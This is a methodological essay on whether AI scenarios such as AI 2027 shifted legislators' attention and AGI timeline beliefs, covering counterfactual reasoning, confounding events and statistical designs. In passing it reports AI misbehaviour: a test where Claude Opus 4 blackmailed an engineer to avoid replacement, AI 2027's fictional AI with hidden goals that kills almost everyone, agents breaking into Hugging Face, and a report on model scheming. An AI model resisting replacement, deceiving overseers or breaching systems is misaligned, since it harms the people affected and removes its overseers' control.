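# Did Published AI Scenarios Change Policy Attention and Timeline Beliefs? How Influence Is Measured

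## The scenarios and the claim that they changed minds

An AI scenario is a published, dated story of how AI development might unfold. Unlike an ordinary forecast, which gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date, a scenario describes one possible path in detail, including what AI systems can do by a given month, how governments respond, and which jobs disappear. Since 2024, several scenarios have reached readers well beyond the people who work on AI. The claim is that these scenarios, above all *AI 2027* (April 2025), put advanced AI on legislators' agendas and changed when people expect it to arrive.

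The first part of that claim is about policy attention, meaning how much legislators and officials address an issue in speeches, hearings, questions, bills and reports, regardless of which policies they adopt. The second part is about timeline beliefs, meaning people's estimates of when AI will reach a stated level. Most often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though each survey or forecasting question defines it differently. Both parts are hard to test because new models, incidents and lobbying were also changing attention and beliefs in the same months.

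### Four published scenarios

The earliest scenario is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a blog post published on 6 August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI. He described how 2022 might go, took that account as given when he wrote about 2023, and continued year by year to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he and his interviewer said he had correctly predicted AI agents and American restrictions on chip sales to China. He conceded that AI propaganda had amounted to much less than he feared.

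Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is more an argument from trend lines than a story. Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the 165-page paper on 4 June 2024. In the abstract for a later talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reasoned that the computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected these trends, along with the gains from turning chatbots into agents, to produce another jump of that size.

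Kokotajlo meanwhile left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 3 April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario at the centre of the influence claim. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. By March 2027 the company has an AI that matches the best human coder, works faster, and runs cheaply enough to use in many copies. By August the AI can do all the thinking that AI research requires, and by December, if the company keeps racing, the AI far exceeds the best human at every cognitive task. The plot splits when staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own. In one ending the company keeps racing its Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other the company slows down and humans keep control.

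The fourth scenario comes from finance. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The S&P 500 has dropped 38%, according to Lichtenberg's summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Real share prices also fell that week, and Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that fiction may have partly caused the dip. Citrini and Shah called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. The memo also differs from the other scenarios in the belief at stake, which is more about what capable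 AI would do to jobs and profits than about when it arrives.

### What AI 2027 claimed about dates

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the April 2025 medians at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland.

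The median date is later than the date on the most likely single path because delays are individually unlikely but collectively likely. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which AI Futures Project posted in the weeks after launch, illustrates this by supposing that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each will probably not happen, so a story built from likely steps leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

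Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts for readability, explained much of this at launch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he told readers that the team had kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected things to go more slowly in about four cases out of five. The correct reading was therefore available from the start, but it wasn't prominent. The authors added a note on modes and medians to the foreword of *AI 2027* only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied confidence in 2027, and that several outlets had compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates how far the authors' forecasts had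 moved. The group also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very clearly.

A reader who "updated to 2027" did change a timeline belief because of the scenario, but chose a date earlier than the median of either Kokotajlo or Lifland, and may have taken it from the cover. Another reader might raise the chance of AGI by 2027 from 2% to 15% (invented numbers) and keep a median of 2040. The second reader's change is much closer to what Alexander asked for, but a survey that collects only medians would not record it.

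The authors' own dates also changed after publication, mostly moving later, although people associate the scenario with earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026, while Lifland's moved to about the start of 2035. Readers who deferred to the authors should therefore have moved their own dates later during 2025, but readers who deferred to the title had no reason to. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than the group's previous update.

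### Five things "influence" can mean

Someone who says a scenario had influence may mean that people heard of it, talked about its subject, changed their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, changed their views on policy, or made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to show that people heard of a scenario. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 site in its first weeks, by its authors' count. A visit shows that someone opened the page, but not that they read to the end, let alone raised AGI with anyone afterwards.

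Discussion of a scenario doesn't prove belief in it either, because a count of articles or speeches that name the scenario includes rebuttals as well as endorsements. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), written for Lawfare's policy readers, discussed *Situational Awareness* to argue that its assumptions needed more scrutiny. Diego Basch, one of the people who engaged most closely with AI 2027, accepted its invitation to bet and staked $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

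Timeline beliefs also don't determine policy views. Two people can agree that AGI is three years off, yet one might want a faster national programme and the other a treaty to slow down. In AI 2027, company researchers and executives look at the same warning signs, but some want to stop using the system while others want to continue at nearly full speed because China is two months behind. A survey that finds shorter timelines among officials therefore wouldn't show which policies they prefer.

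People's beliefs do not determine what they will do. In an argument in the comments of the AI Futures Project blog, a reader told Kokotajlo that anyone who believed his forecast should be forming a political action committee and getting followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo replied that advocacy was not his skill and that others would do it better. If such a strong belief does not determine what Kokotajlo himself does, it is a poor guide to what a busy legislator will do.

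The forms don't have to occur in order, either. A committee aide might read AI 2027 and brief a member, whose views might shift even if the member never hears of the scenario. A poll of whether legislators have heard of it would miss that case. So the strength of the evidence for one form doesn't settle whether another occurred.

### What the authors wanted, and whether they think it worked

*AI 2027* says in its foreword, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and denies that the scenario is a recommendation. It also expresses a hope to "spark a broad conversation" and promises thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Alexander's stated hope at launch was closer to persuasion. He wanted the scenario to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least to get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". Basch's bet counts as a success by the second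 standard.

Lifland gave a similar account in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that few people had tried to play an AI future all the way through, and that the team thought a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked who the posts were for, Kokotajlo put being correct first, explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience second, and targeting powerful groups "maybe third". He added that he and his colleagues do talk to people in government, but that it isn't their main priority.

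Kokotajlo said the strategy "seems to have worked historically", though he was open to persuasion that another would do better. He did not say what it had achieved. Lifland said the scenario received attention at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and he thought many people had updated in the right direction, toward "it could happen quickly". But he also said that the title had helped to focus attention on timelines more than the team foresaw, that some people had seized on the exact year 2027, and that he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario.

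These reports are useful because they come from people who saw the reaction up close, but they are weak evidence that the scenarios had an effect. Lifland's 90th percentile is relative to his own prior guess, which could have been low. He gives no count to support his impression that many people updated, and readers who write to authors or attend their talks are not a random sample of the audience. The reported disappointments deserve somewhat more weight because the authors had no motive to invent them.

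### Influence as a difference from what would have happened

The influence of a scenario is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had nobody published it:

effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a legislature mention AGI 40 times in the month before a scenario appears, and 70 times in a month five months later. If other news was already raising mentions by 5 a month, they would have reached 65 without the scenario. The effect of the scenario is then 70 − 65 = 5 mentions a month, and crediting it with the whole rise of 30 overstates its effect sixfold.

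Nobody can observe the 65 mentions that would have occurred without the scenario. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 55 to 75, the effect could be anything from 15 extra mentions to 5 fewer, and counting the actual 70 more carefully would not narrow that range. Most of the work in measuring influence is estimating what would have happened without the scenario, using an earlier trend, a comparable group that the scenario did not reach, or an experiment that randomly assigns who reads it.

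The size of the effect also depends on what the counterfactual removes. AI 2027 arrived with a launch campaign, and Alexander wrote that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. If the interviews had happened without the text, some of the effect would probably remain. Without either, another scenario might have taken its place; Alexander named two earlier writers who had published AI scenarios. The 2021 essay may also deserve part of the credit, since Alexander opened his launch post with its record of successful predictions.

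A scenario can also matter by speeding up a change that would have happened anyway. In the invented example, mentions were rising by 5 a month, so they would have reached 70 one month later without any scenario. Whether that month's head start matters depends on whether something like a vote happens during it.

A scenario may instead give people words for what they already think. When *Situational Awareness* appeared, Axios (2024) described it as a "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations", and Aschenbrenner opened it with what people in San Francisco were talking about, so the views were already circulating before he wrote them down. Lifland made a related point about newcomers to AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI. He thought those who came through AI 2027 probably understand the threat more clearly than they would have "through some other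 path". This comparison assumes they would have joined the field anyway, so it concerns how well newcomers understand the threat, not how many join.

Readers who already agreed with a scenario and now cite it are the hardest to distinguish from readers it persuaded. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post about reactions to AI 2027 reported sharing the scenario because it matched what they had already been thinking for two years. An official in the same position might quote it in a speech and name its authors. The speech would be a clear record of the scenario being cited, even if the official would have given the same speech with a different citation.

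## Other events that could explain the same changes

To estimate what would have happened without *AI 2027*, a researcher has to account for everything else that could have changed attention and beliefs in the same months. A confounder either affects both the scenario and the outcome or occurs at the same time as the scenario, so people can mistake its effect for the scenario's. The clearest example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, thirteen days after the scenario came out. An official who began to talk about AGI that May might have read the scenario, tried o3, done both, or done neither.

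### Kinds of confounder

o3 was a simultaneous event. Such events can hide an effect as well as mimic one. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, the day before *AI 2027* appeared, and the argument over trade probably took up time that Congress and the newspapers might otherwise have given to AI. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, met the same problem when he compared share prices around the release of two Chinese models. He declined to treat the price falls even as upper bounds on what the releases did, because other news could have offset part of their effect. For the same reason, the total rise in AGI mentions after April 2025 is not a ceiling on the effect of *AI 2027*.

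A scenario and a rise in attention can also share a cause. Fast progress in AI gives some people a reason to write scenarios and gives legislators a reason to worry. Anyone who saw the progress that Aschenbrenner described could have become concerned without reading him. Attention was already growing before the scenarios came out, as we would expect if progress drives both. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the proceedings of Congress and the UK Parliament kept rising in 2020, though they fell in Canada's Parliament.

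Causation may also run the other way, from interest to the scenario. The widely read scenarios all date from 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had created an audience for them. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) found that posts about Anthropic's Claude on the social network rose in early 2026 and stayed high, but that the rise began before either of the two Claude events being tracked. Comparing the 2025 average with the weeks after those events would wrongly attribute the earlier rise to them. The same comparison would overstate the effect of a scenario published during such a rise.

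Promotion and lobbying around a scenario can reach legislators even if the scenario itself doesn't. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched US lobbying disclosures for AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation.

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients |
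|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. The fastest growth came before *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, and growth was slowest in the year *AI 2027* appeared, so neither scenario started the boom. The totals count people rather than spending, and a lobbyist who worked on AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on little else. The totals are also a poor guide to who was talking about AGI, because corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, and a hospital association or a retailer has little reason to bring up superintelligence. Advocacy groups that campaign on AI risk are more likely to have prompted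 speeches about AGI, for example in the House of Lords, but they make up a small part of these figures. Legislators' attention also causes some of the lobbying, since firms hire lobbyists when a bill threatens them.

The last problem is selection, which begins with the choice of which scenario to study. Suppose that fifty people publish AI scenarios, that none has any effect, and that AGI mentions in the month after each one vary by chance around the trend with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the scenario followed by the most mentions will have about 22 more than the trend predicts. If people remember that scenario as the influential one and a researcher then studies it, the data will seem to confirm its reputation. Researchers can avoid this by listing scenarios by publication date before looking at what followed them, and by including those that hardly anyone read. The scenarios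 by the two earlier writers whom Alexander named in his launch post would belong on that list.

### A calendar of rival events

The calendar below sets the scenarios among the events most likely to have moved attention or timeline beliefs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
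| 30 May 2023 | AI executives and researchers sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 3 April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4; the US House passes a bill that would stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years |
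| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 22 February 2026 | Citrini Research and Shah publish their memo |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack; the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
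| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace of development |
| By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI announces a wider pause covering its most capable models |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety |

Several of these events resemble something in *AI 2027*, which makes them serious rival explanations. Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him. This could remind a reader of the moment in the scenario when staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own, but someone who had never heard of the scenario could also see such signs in the test. Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant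 to timeline beliefs. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, could barely measure the model.

The most events fell in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack that the company traced to a swarm of its own agents. Anadolu Agency carried Anthropic's disclosure two weeks after Hugging Face's. Axios reported the August pause, and the Associated Press reported the wider September pause and the accord that followed. Amodei also published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). With so many events in three months, a rise in AGI speeches that autumn would be very weak evidence that a scenario from the previous year had influenced policy attention.

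Even a careful list of confounders will miss some events. For the three days around the release of Kimi K3, Taboga listed the earnings season, a repricing of semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. His table doesn't include Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack, which came on the day of the release.

### What ChatGPT did to attention

ChatGPT shows how far attention can move without a prominent scenario, because no widely read one was circulating when OpenAI launched it.

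The clearest figures are for news coverage. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a 6.4-fold increase, although they describe the rise as tenfold in the abstract. Articles also cited experts and political leaders more and linked AI more closely with danger. So the amount and tone of coverage can both change sharply without a published scenario.

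Some of the sixfold rise may come from the method. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and "ChatGPT" was one of their search terms. The rise is also not all due to ChatGPT, because GPT-4 and both open letters came out in the six months after its launch. Ryazanov and colleagues make no formal causal claim. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) attributes a similar rise in headlines partly to Microsoft's relaunch of Bing in February 2023 and to GPT-4 in March. That study began collecting headlines only a week before ChatGPT came out, so it has almost no baseline.

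Searches for AI also clearly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain. Ryazanov and colleagues read Google Trends as showing interest in AI "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the year before. But Google Trends reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can't show a rise of more than about two orders of magnitude.

Legislatures seem to have increased their attention to AI more slowly than newspapers, which multiplied their coverage within months. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland, and found that discussion of AI, mostly about ethics and regulation, rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT. For the United States, *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports 136 mentions of AI in congressional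 committee reports in 2023–24, up 83.8% from the previous two-year Congress.

The existing trend accounts for much of the growth elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and have grown more than ninefold since 2016. Ninefold growth over eight years averages about 32% a year, so growth in 2024 was slower than average, even though the year was full of AI news and included the publication of *Situational Awareness*.

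Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) extends the record past the publication of *AI 2027*. It uses keywords to find speeches that touched on AI or automation among about 1.5 million given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Such speeches rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The data start after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show its effect, and the yearly figures are too coarse to isolate the effect of a scenario. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work, including jobs, skills and productivity, rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the whole increase in AI speeches. A researcher who used the count of AI speeches to measure interest in AGI would mostly be measuring interest in other topics.

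*How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German research institute CAIS of work by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, reports that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. Suter and colleagues found a surge in the volume of AI discussion in the same parliament, so members apparently said more about AI while continuing to describe it as something that coordinated regulation could govern.

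### The interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares a measure's level and trend before and after a known date. The usual equation is

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t−T)·D + e

Y is the outcome at time t, for example AGI mentions in a given month, and T is the date of the event. b0 is the starting level and b1 is the slope before the event. D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards, so b2 is the jump at the event. (t−T) is the time since the event, so b3 is the change in slope afterwards. The error, e, is everything the equation leaves out.

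As an invented example, let b0 = 30, b1 = 5, T = 6, b2 = 10 and b3 = 2. In month 9 the old trend alone would give 30 + 5 × 9 = 75 mentions. The equation gives 75 + 10 + 2 × 3 = 91, so the estimated effect that month is 16 mentions.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies this design to daily posts in an online community for people with AI companions, with the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as T, and estimates the jump and the change of slope separately. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) applies a version of it to 175 features of headlines and two release dates, which makes 350 regressions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 17 or 18 apparent effects in that many regressions. Someone who tracks dozens of AI phrases in a parliament's records would have the same problem.

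The design assumes that, without the event, the earlier straight-line trend would have continued. But attention to AI has grown more like compound interest than a straight line. A series that grows by 30% a year without interruption runs 100, 130, 169, 220, 286. A straight line fitted to the first three values predicts 202 and 237 for the next two, which is 18 and 49 too low. An event placed after the third year would therefore appear to have a large and growing effect, even though the growth rate never changed. Fitting the equation to the logarithm of the counts fixes this particular error, provided that the growth rate would have stayed the same without the event.

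The choice of cut-off date, T, also matters. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examines 146,239 congressional press releases for em dashes, which are often associated with chatbot prose, using a cut-off fixed in advance at the launch of ChatGPT. Of 262 offices, 75.6% had a higher average use of em dashes after that date than before it. But the quarterly series stays flat through 2024 and rises only in 2025, more than two years after the cut-off, so anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would have found a real change but dated it too early.

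Attention to a new model also tends to fade, and the equation has no term for that. On Bluesky, Huynh and colleagues found that posts about DeepSeek and ChatGPT spiked at the releases of R1 and GPT-5, then fell. If the fitted jump is 20 and the change in slope is −4 a month, the estimated effect reaches zero after five months and then turns negative, as if the release had suppressed discussion. A better equation would let the jump decay towards a baseline.

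### Why AI 2027 and o3 cannot be separated by month

Suppose the trend predicts 60 AGI mentions a month in some legislature, but from May 2025 onwards there are 90, which is 30 more than predicted. In monthly data, D switches from 0 to 1 in April for both *AI 2027* and o3. The two columns of data are identical, so a regression can estimate only the sum of the two effects. Attributing all 30 extra mentions to the scenario fits the data exactly as well as attributing all 30 to o3, or attributing 50 to the scenario and −20 to o3.

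Counting days within April helps only a little in separating the effect of *AI 2027* from that of o3. The scenario was online for 28 of the month's 30 days, and o3 was available for 15. At a steady rate of one extra mention a day, there would be 28 in April if the scenario caused them all and 15 if o3 did. The expected counts differ by 13 in April and are the same in every later month. An April figure of 21 or 22 extra mentions would fit either explanation in a legislature where the monthly count commonly goes up or down by 10.

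Daily data work better when the reaction is quick. At 60 mentions a month, the thirteen days from 3 to 15 April should produce 26, and chance would typically move that total by about 5 in either direction. An extra 30 mentions a month would add 13 to the total and would probably be visible, but an extra 5 a month would add only about 2, too few to detect. Detection is harder in practice because mentions cluster in a few debates, and because Easter recesses in Congress and the House of Commons removed sitting days from that April.

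The larger obstacle is the delay between publication and effect. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Huynh and colleagues placed the peak of mainstream attention on 27 January, after news of its app's popularity and a fall in technology shares had spread. If a scenario takes a week or two to get from its first readers to a committee's staff, its effect would arrive at about the same time as o3, and daily data couldn't separate the two. Llama 4 also came out on 5 April, so only the first two days are free of a major model release.

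### What comparisons can repair

Placebo dates test whether the method finds effects where there are none. The researcher runs the same model on, for example, 100 dates on which nothing relevant happened. If ten of them produce a jump as large as the one on 3 April 2025, that jump is not unusual. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* runs a similar test with earlier language models, which had too few users to have changed how journalists write. Placebo tests guard against mistaking ordinary fluctuations or a badly fitted trend for an effect. They cannot separate the scenario's effect from o3's, because a jump caused by either would stand out from the placebo dates.

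Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group or topic with the change in an unexposed one:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

If AGI mentions rise from 40 to 70 while deepfake mentions rise from 50 to 65, the estimate is 30 − 15 = 15. Subtracting the deepfake increase removes anything that raised both by the same amount, such as extra sitting days or more general interest in AI stories. The method assumes that mentions of the two topics would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is hard to believe here because a strong reasoning model such as o3 gives people more reason to discuss AGI than deepfakes. Some of o3's effect would therefore remain in the 15.

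Comparing countries doesn't easily separate the scenario's influence from o3's. o3 reached most legislatures at once, which helps the comparison, but so did the scenario, as a free website in English. Some parliaments may have had fewer readers of the scenario than others, but none was clearly unexposed to it.

A synthetic control replaces the single comparison with a weighted mix of unexposed series, with weights chosen so that the mix tracks the exposed series before the event. Suppose a mix of 50% deepfake mentions, 30% chip export mentions and 20% data centre mentions matches AGI mentions at 40 a month before the event. If those topics then rise to 52, 70 and 65 mentions a month, the mix gives 26 + 21 + 13 = 60. If AGI mentions actually reach 70, the estimated effect is 10 a month. A good match over a long period before the event makes this comparison more credible than one with a single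 hand-picked topic.

But other events also affect each series in the comparison mix. The number of data centre lobbyists that Tanglis and O'Grady counted rose from 153 in 2024 to 406 in 2025. If the lobbyists' work raised mentions of data centres, the mix would rise for reasons unconnected with AGI, and the estimate for *AI 2027* would be too low. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) offers many more possible comparison series, with speeches from 28 European parliaments sorted into 21 policy topics. However, its topics are broad, and they are measured as shares of a fixed total, so more talk about AI automatically means a smaller share for something else. The comparison series would then fall because of the change being studied.

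To remove the effect of o3, the comparison series would have to respond to o3 as strongly as AGI mentions do, and not respond to *AI 2027* at all. It is hard to think of a topic that would, because people who care about o3 tend to care about *AI 2027* too. A better weighting formula would not help if no such series exists.

### The reply that a scenario works through later news

A defender of the influence claim can argue that *AI 2027* may have changed little in April 2025 but taught people what to look for, so that they reacted more strongly when Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, a researcher who subtracts the effect of later news also subtracts part of the scenario's effect.

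This is a claim about an interaction, and a regression can express it:

Y = c0 + c1·S + c2·N + c3·S·N + e

S is 1 for people who have encountered the scenario, and N is 1 after the news. c1 is the effect of the scenario without the news, c2 is the effect of the news on people who don't know the scenario, and c3 is the extra effect of the news on people who do. For example, if the Hugging Face attack led officials unfamiliar with *AI 2027* to mention loss of control 20 more times, and led an equally large and otherwise similar group who had read it to do so 35 more times, c3 would be 15. If the argument is right, c3 is positive even if c1 is zero.

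If *AI 2027* changed how readers interpret AI news, readers and non-readers should differ most in their reactions to news that resembles its plot. They should differ more after the blackmail test, in which a model resisted replacement, than after the release of GPT-5, a somewhat better chatbot. Readers should also begin to use the scenario's terms and refer to its sequence of events. If readers reacted more strongly than non-readers to every kind of AI news, including deepfakes, the likelier explanation is that people interested in AI are the ones who read AI scenarios.

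That last possibility makes c3 hard to estimate from public records. Officials chose whether to read *AI 2027*, and those who did probably followed AI closely already. Comparing reactions to incidents before and after April 2025 avoids this self-selection problem but requires pairs of similar incidents, and nothing before the scenario was much like the events of July 2026. By then, many non-readers had also picked up its ideas second-hand, so they can't serve as an unexposed comparison group. Timing is also weak evidence, because a rise in attention in April 2025 would support a direct effect and a rise fifteen months later would support a delayed one. Almost any pattern fits unless those who claim an effect say beforehand which news should trigger it.

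Even a well-measured c3 would not show how to divide the credit between the scenario and the news. If an extra 15 mentions occur only when people have both, it is as reasonable to say that the attack made the scenario persuasive as that the scenario helped people understand the attack. Officials also had other ways to understand the news. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and news coverage had begun to link AI with danger within six months of ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament's steady narratives suggest that some institutions fit even very large events into the frame they already have. That study stops in 2024, so it cannot show what effect *AI 2027* had, but it gives some reason to doubt that legislators lacked a way to interpret the incidents when they happened.

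## Mentions in legislative records and what lies behind them

Legislatures publish most of what their members say in public, so anyone can search years of speeches for a phrase. The counts by Stanford HAI, Suter and colleagues, and Chueri and Törnberg cover AI in general, so they don't show how much of the talk is about AGI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) or *AI 2027*. Measuring that requires narrower searches, and the results depend heavily on how the researcher designs the search.

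### How to count mentions

A congressional hearing leaves several records: the transcript, witnesses' written testimony, their written answers to later questions, and any documents that members add. A text can therefore enter the record without anyone mentioning it aloud. One U.S. House of Representatives hearing record includes a member-submitted report on scheming by AI models, written by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The record of *Shaping Tomorrow*, a House Oversight Committee hearing held in September 2025, lists an article about Google's AlphaEvolve coding system and written questions that readers may have to request. If a member had submitted *AI 2027* in this way, a search of speeches would miss it.

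Searching every record has the opposite problem, because it counts one statement several times. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave a date for powerful AI in written testimony to a House committee in June 2025. He repeated it at the hearing and gave a version of it in written answers that September. All three mentions reflect one company's forecast.

Keyword searches can also return false matches and miss relevant mentions. In Congress, "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns, so a tax bill could sharply inflate the apparent interest in advanced AI. "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, is less ambiguous, but Baroness Neville-Jones once referred in the House of Lords to "the ASI Security Institute", evidently meaning the government's AI Security Institute. A search for "AI 2027" misses anyone who describes the scenario without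 naming it, and broadening the search to "2027" brings in unrelated references to that year.

Counts also need a denominator, because 60 mentions in 30 sitting days is the same rate as 40 mentions in 20. Dividing by all speeches shows whether legislators are giving AGI more of their time, while dividing by speeches about AI shows whether AGI is displacing other AI topics. Counting speakers as well as mentions also helps, because one legislator can account for a whole month's mentions.

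Then someone has to read each mention and record who made it and why. A member chooses to raise a subject, whereas a committee often already knows the views of the witness it invites. The speaker may endorse a text, reject it or just use it to introduce a topic. In December 2023, the *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank, quoted a viral Financial Times article by the investor Ian Hogarth about "God-like AI". ITIF clearly cited the article but did not endorse it, using it to define the kind of AI under discussion before describing ways such AI could "hypothetically" cause existential harm. A search for citations can also miss more important events. Two months after Hogarth's article appeared, the UK government chose him to chair its AI taskforce. A search for the article's title would not find that appointment, whether or not the article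 helped him get it.

Two people should label the mentions separately, but their raw agreement can still mislead. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 mentions as merely naming the scenario and 10 as endorsing it. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the mentions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If the two people actually agree on 91% of the mentions, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and the number of endorsements is not very reliable.

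### What Congress cited in June 2025

On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI competition with China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Nobody names *AI 2027* in the full transcript. The hearing was a natural place to look for the scenario's influence on legislators' agendas, because Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, said Congress had never discussed AGI so seriously.

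A careless search for "2027" would give the wrong impression. Clark said it all four times it occurs, twice when he gave his date for powerful AI and twice when he called for 50 gigawatts of electricity for the AI industry.

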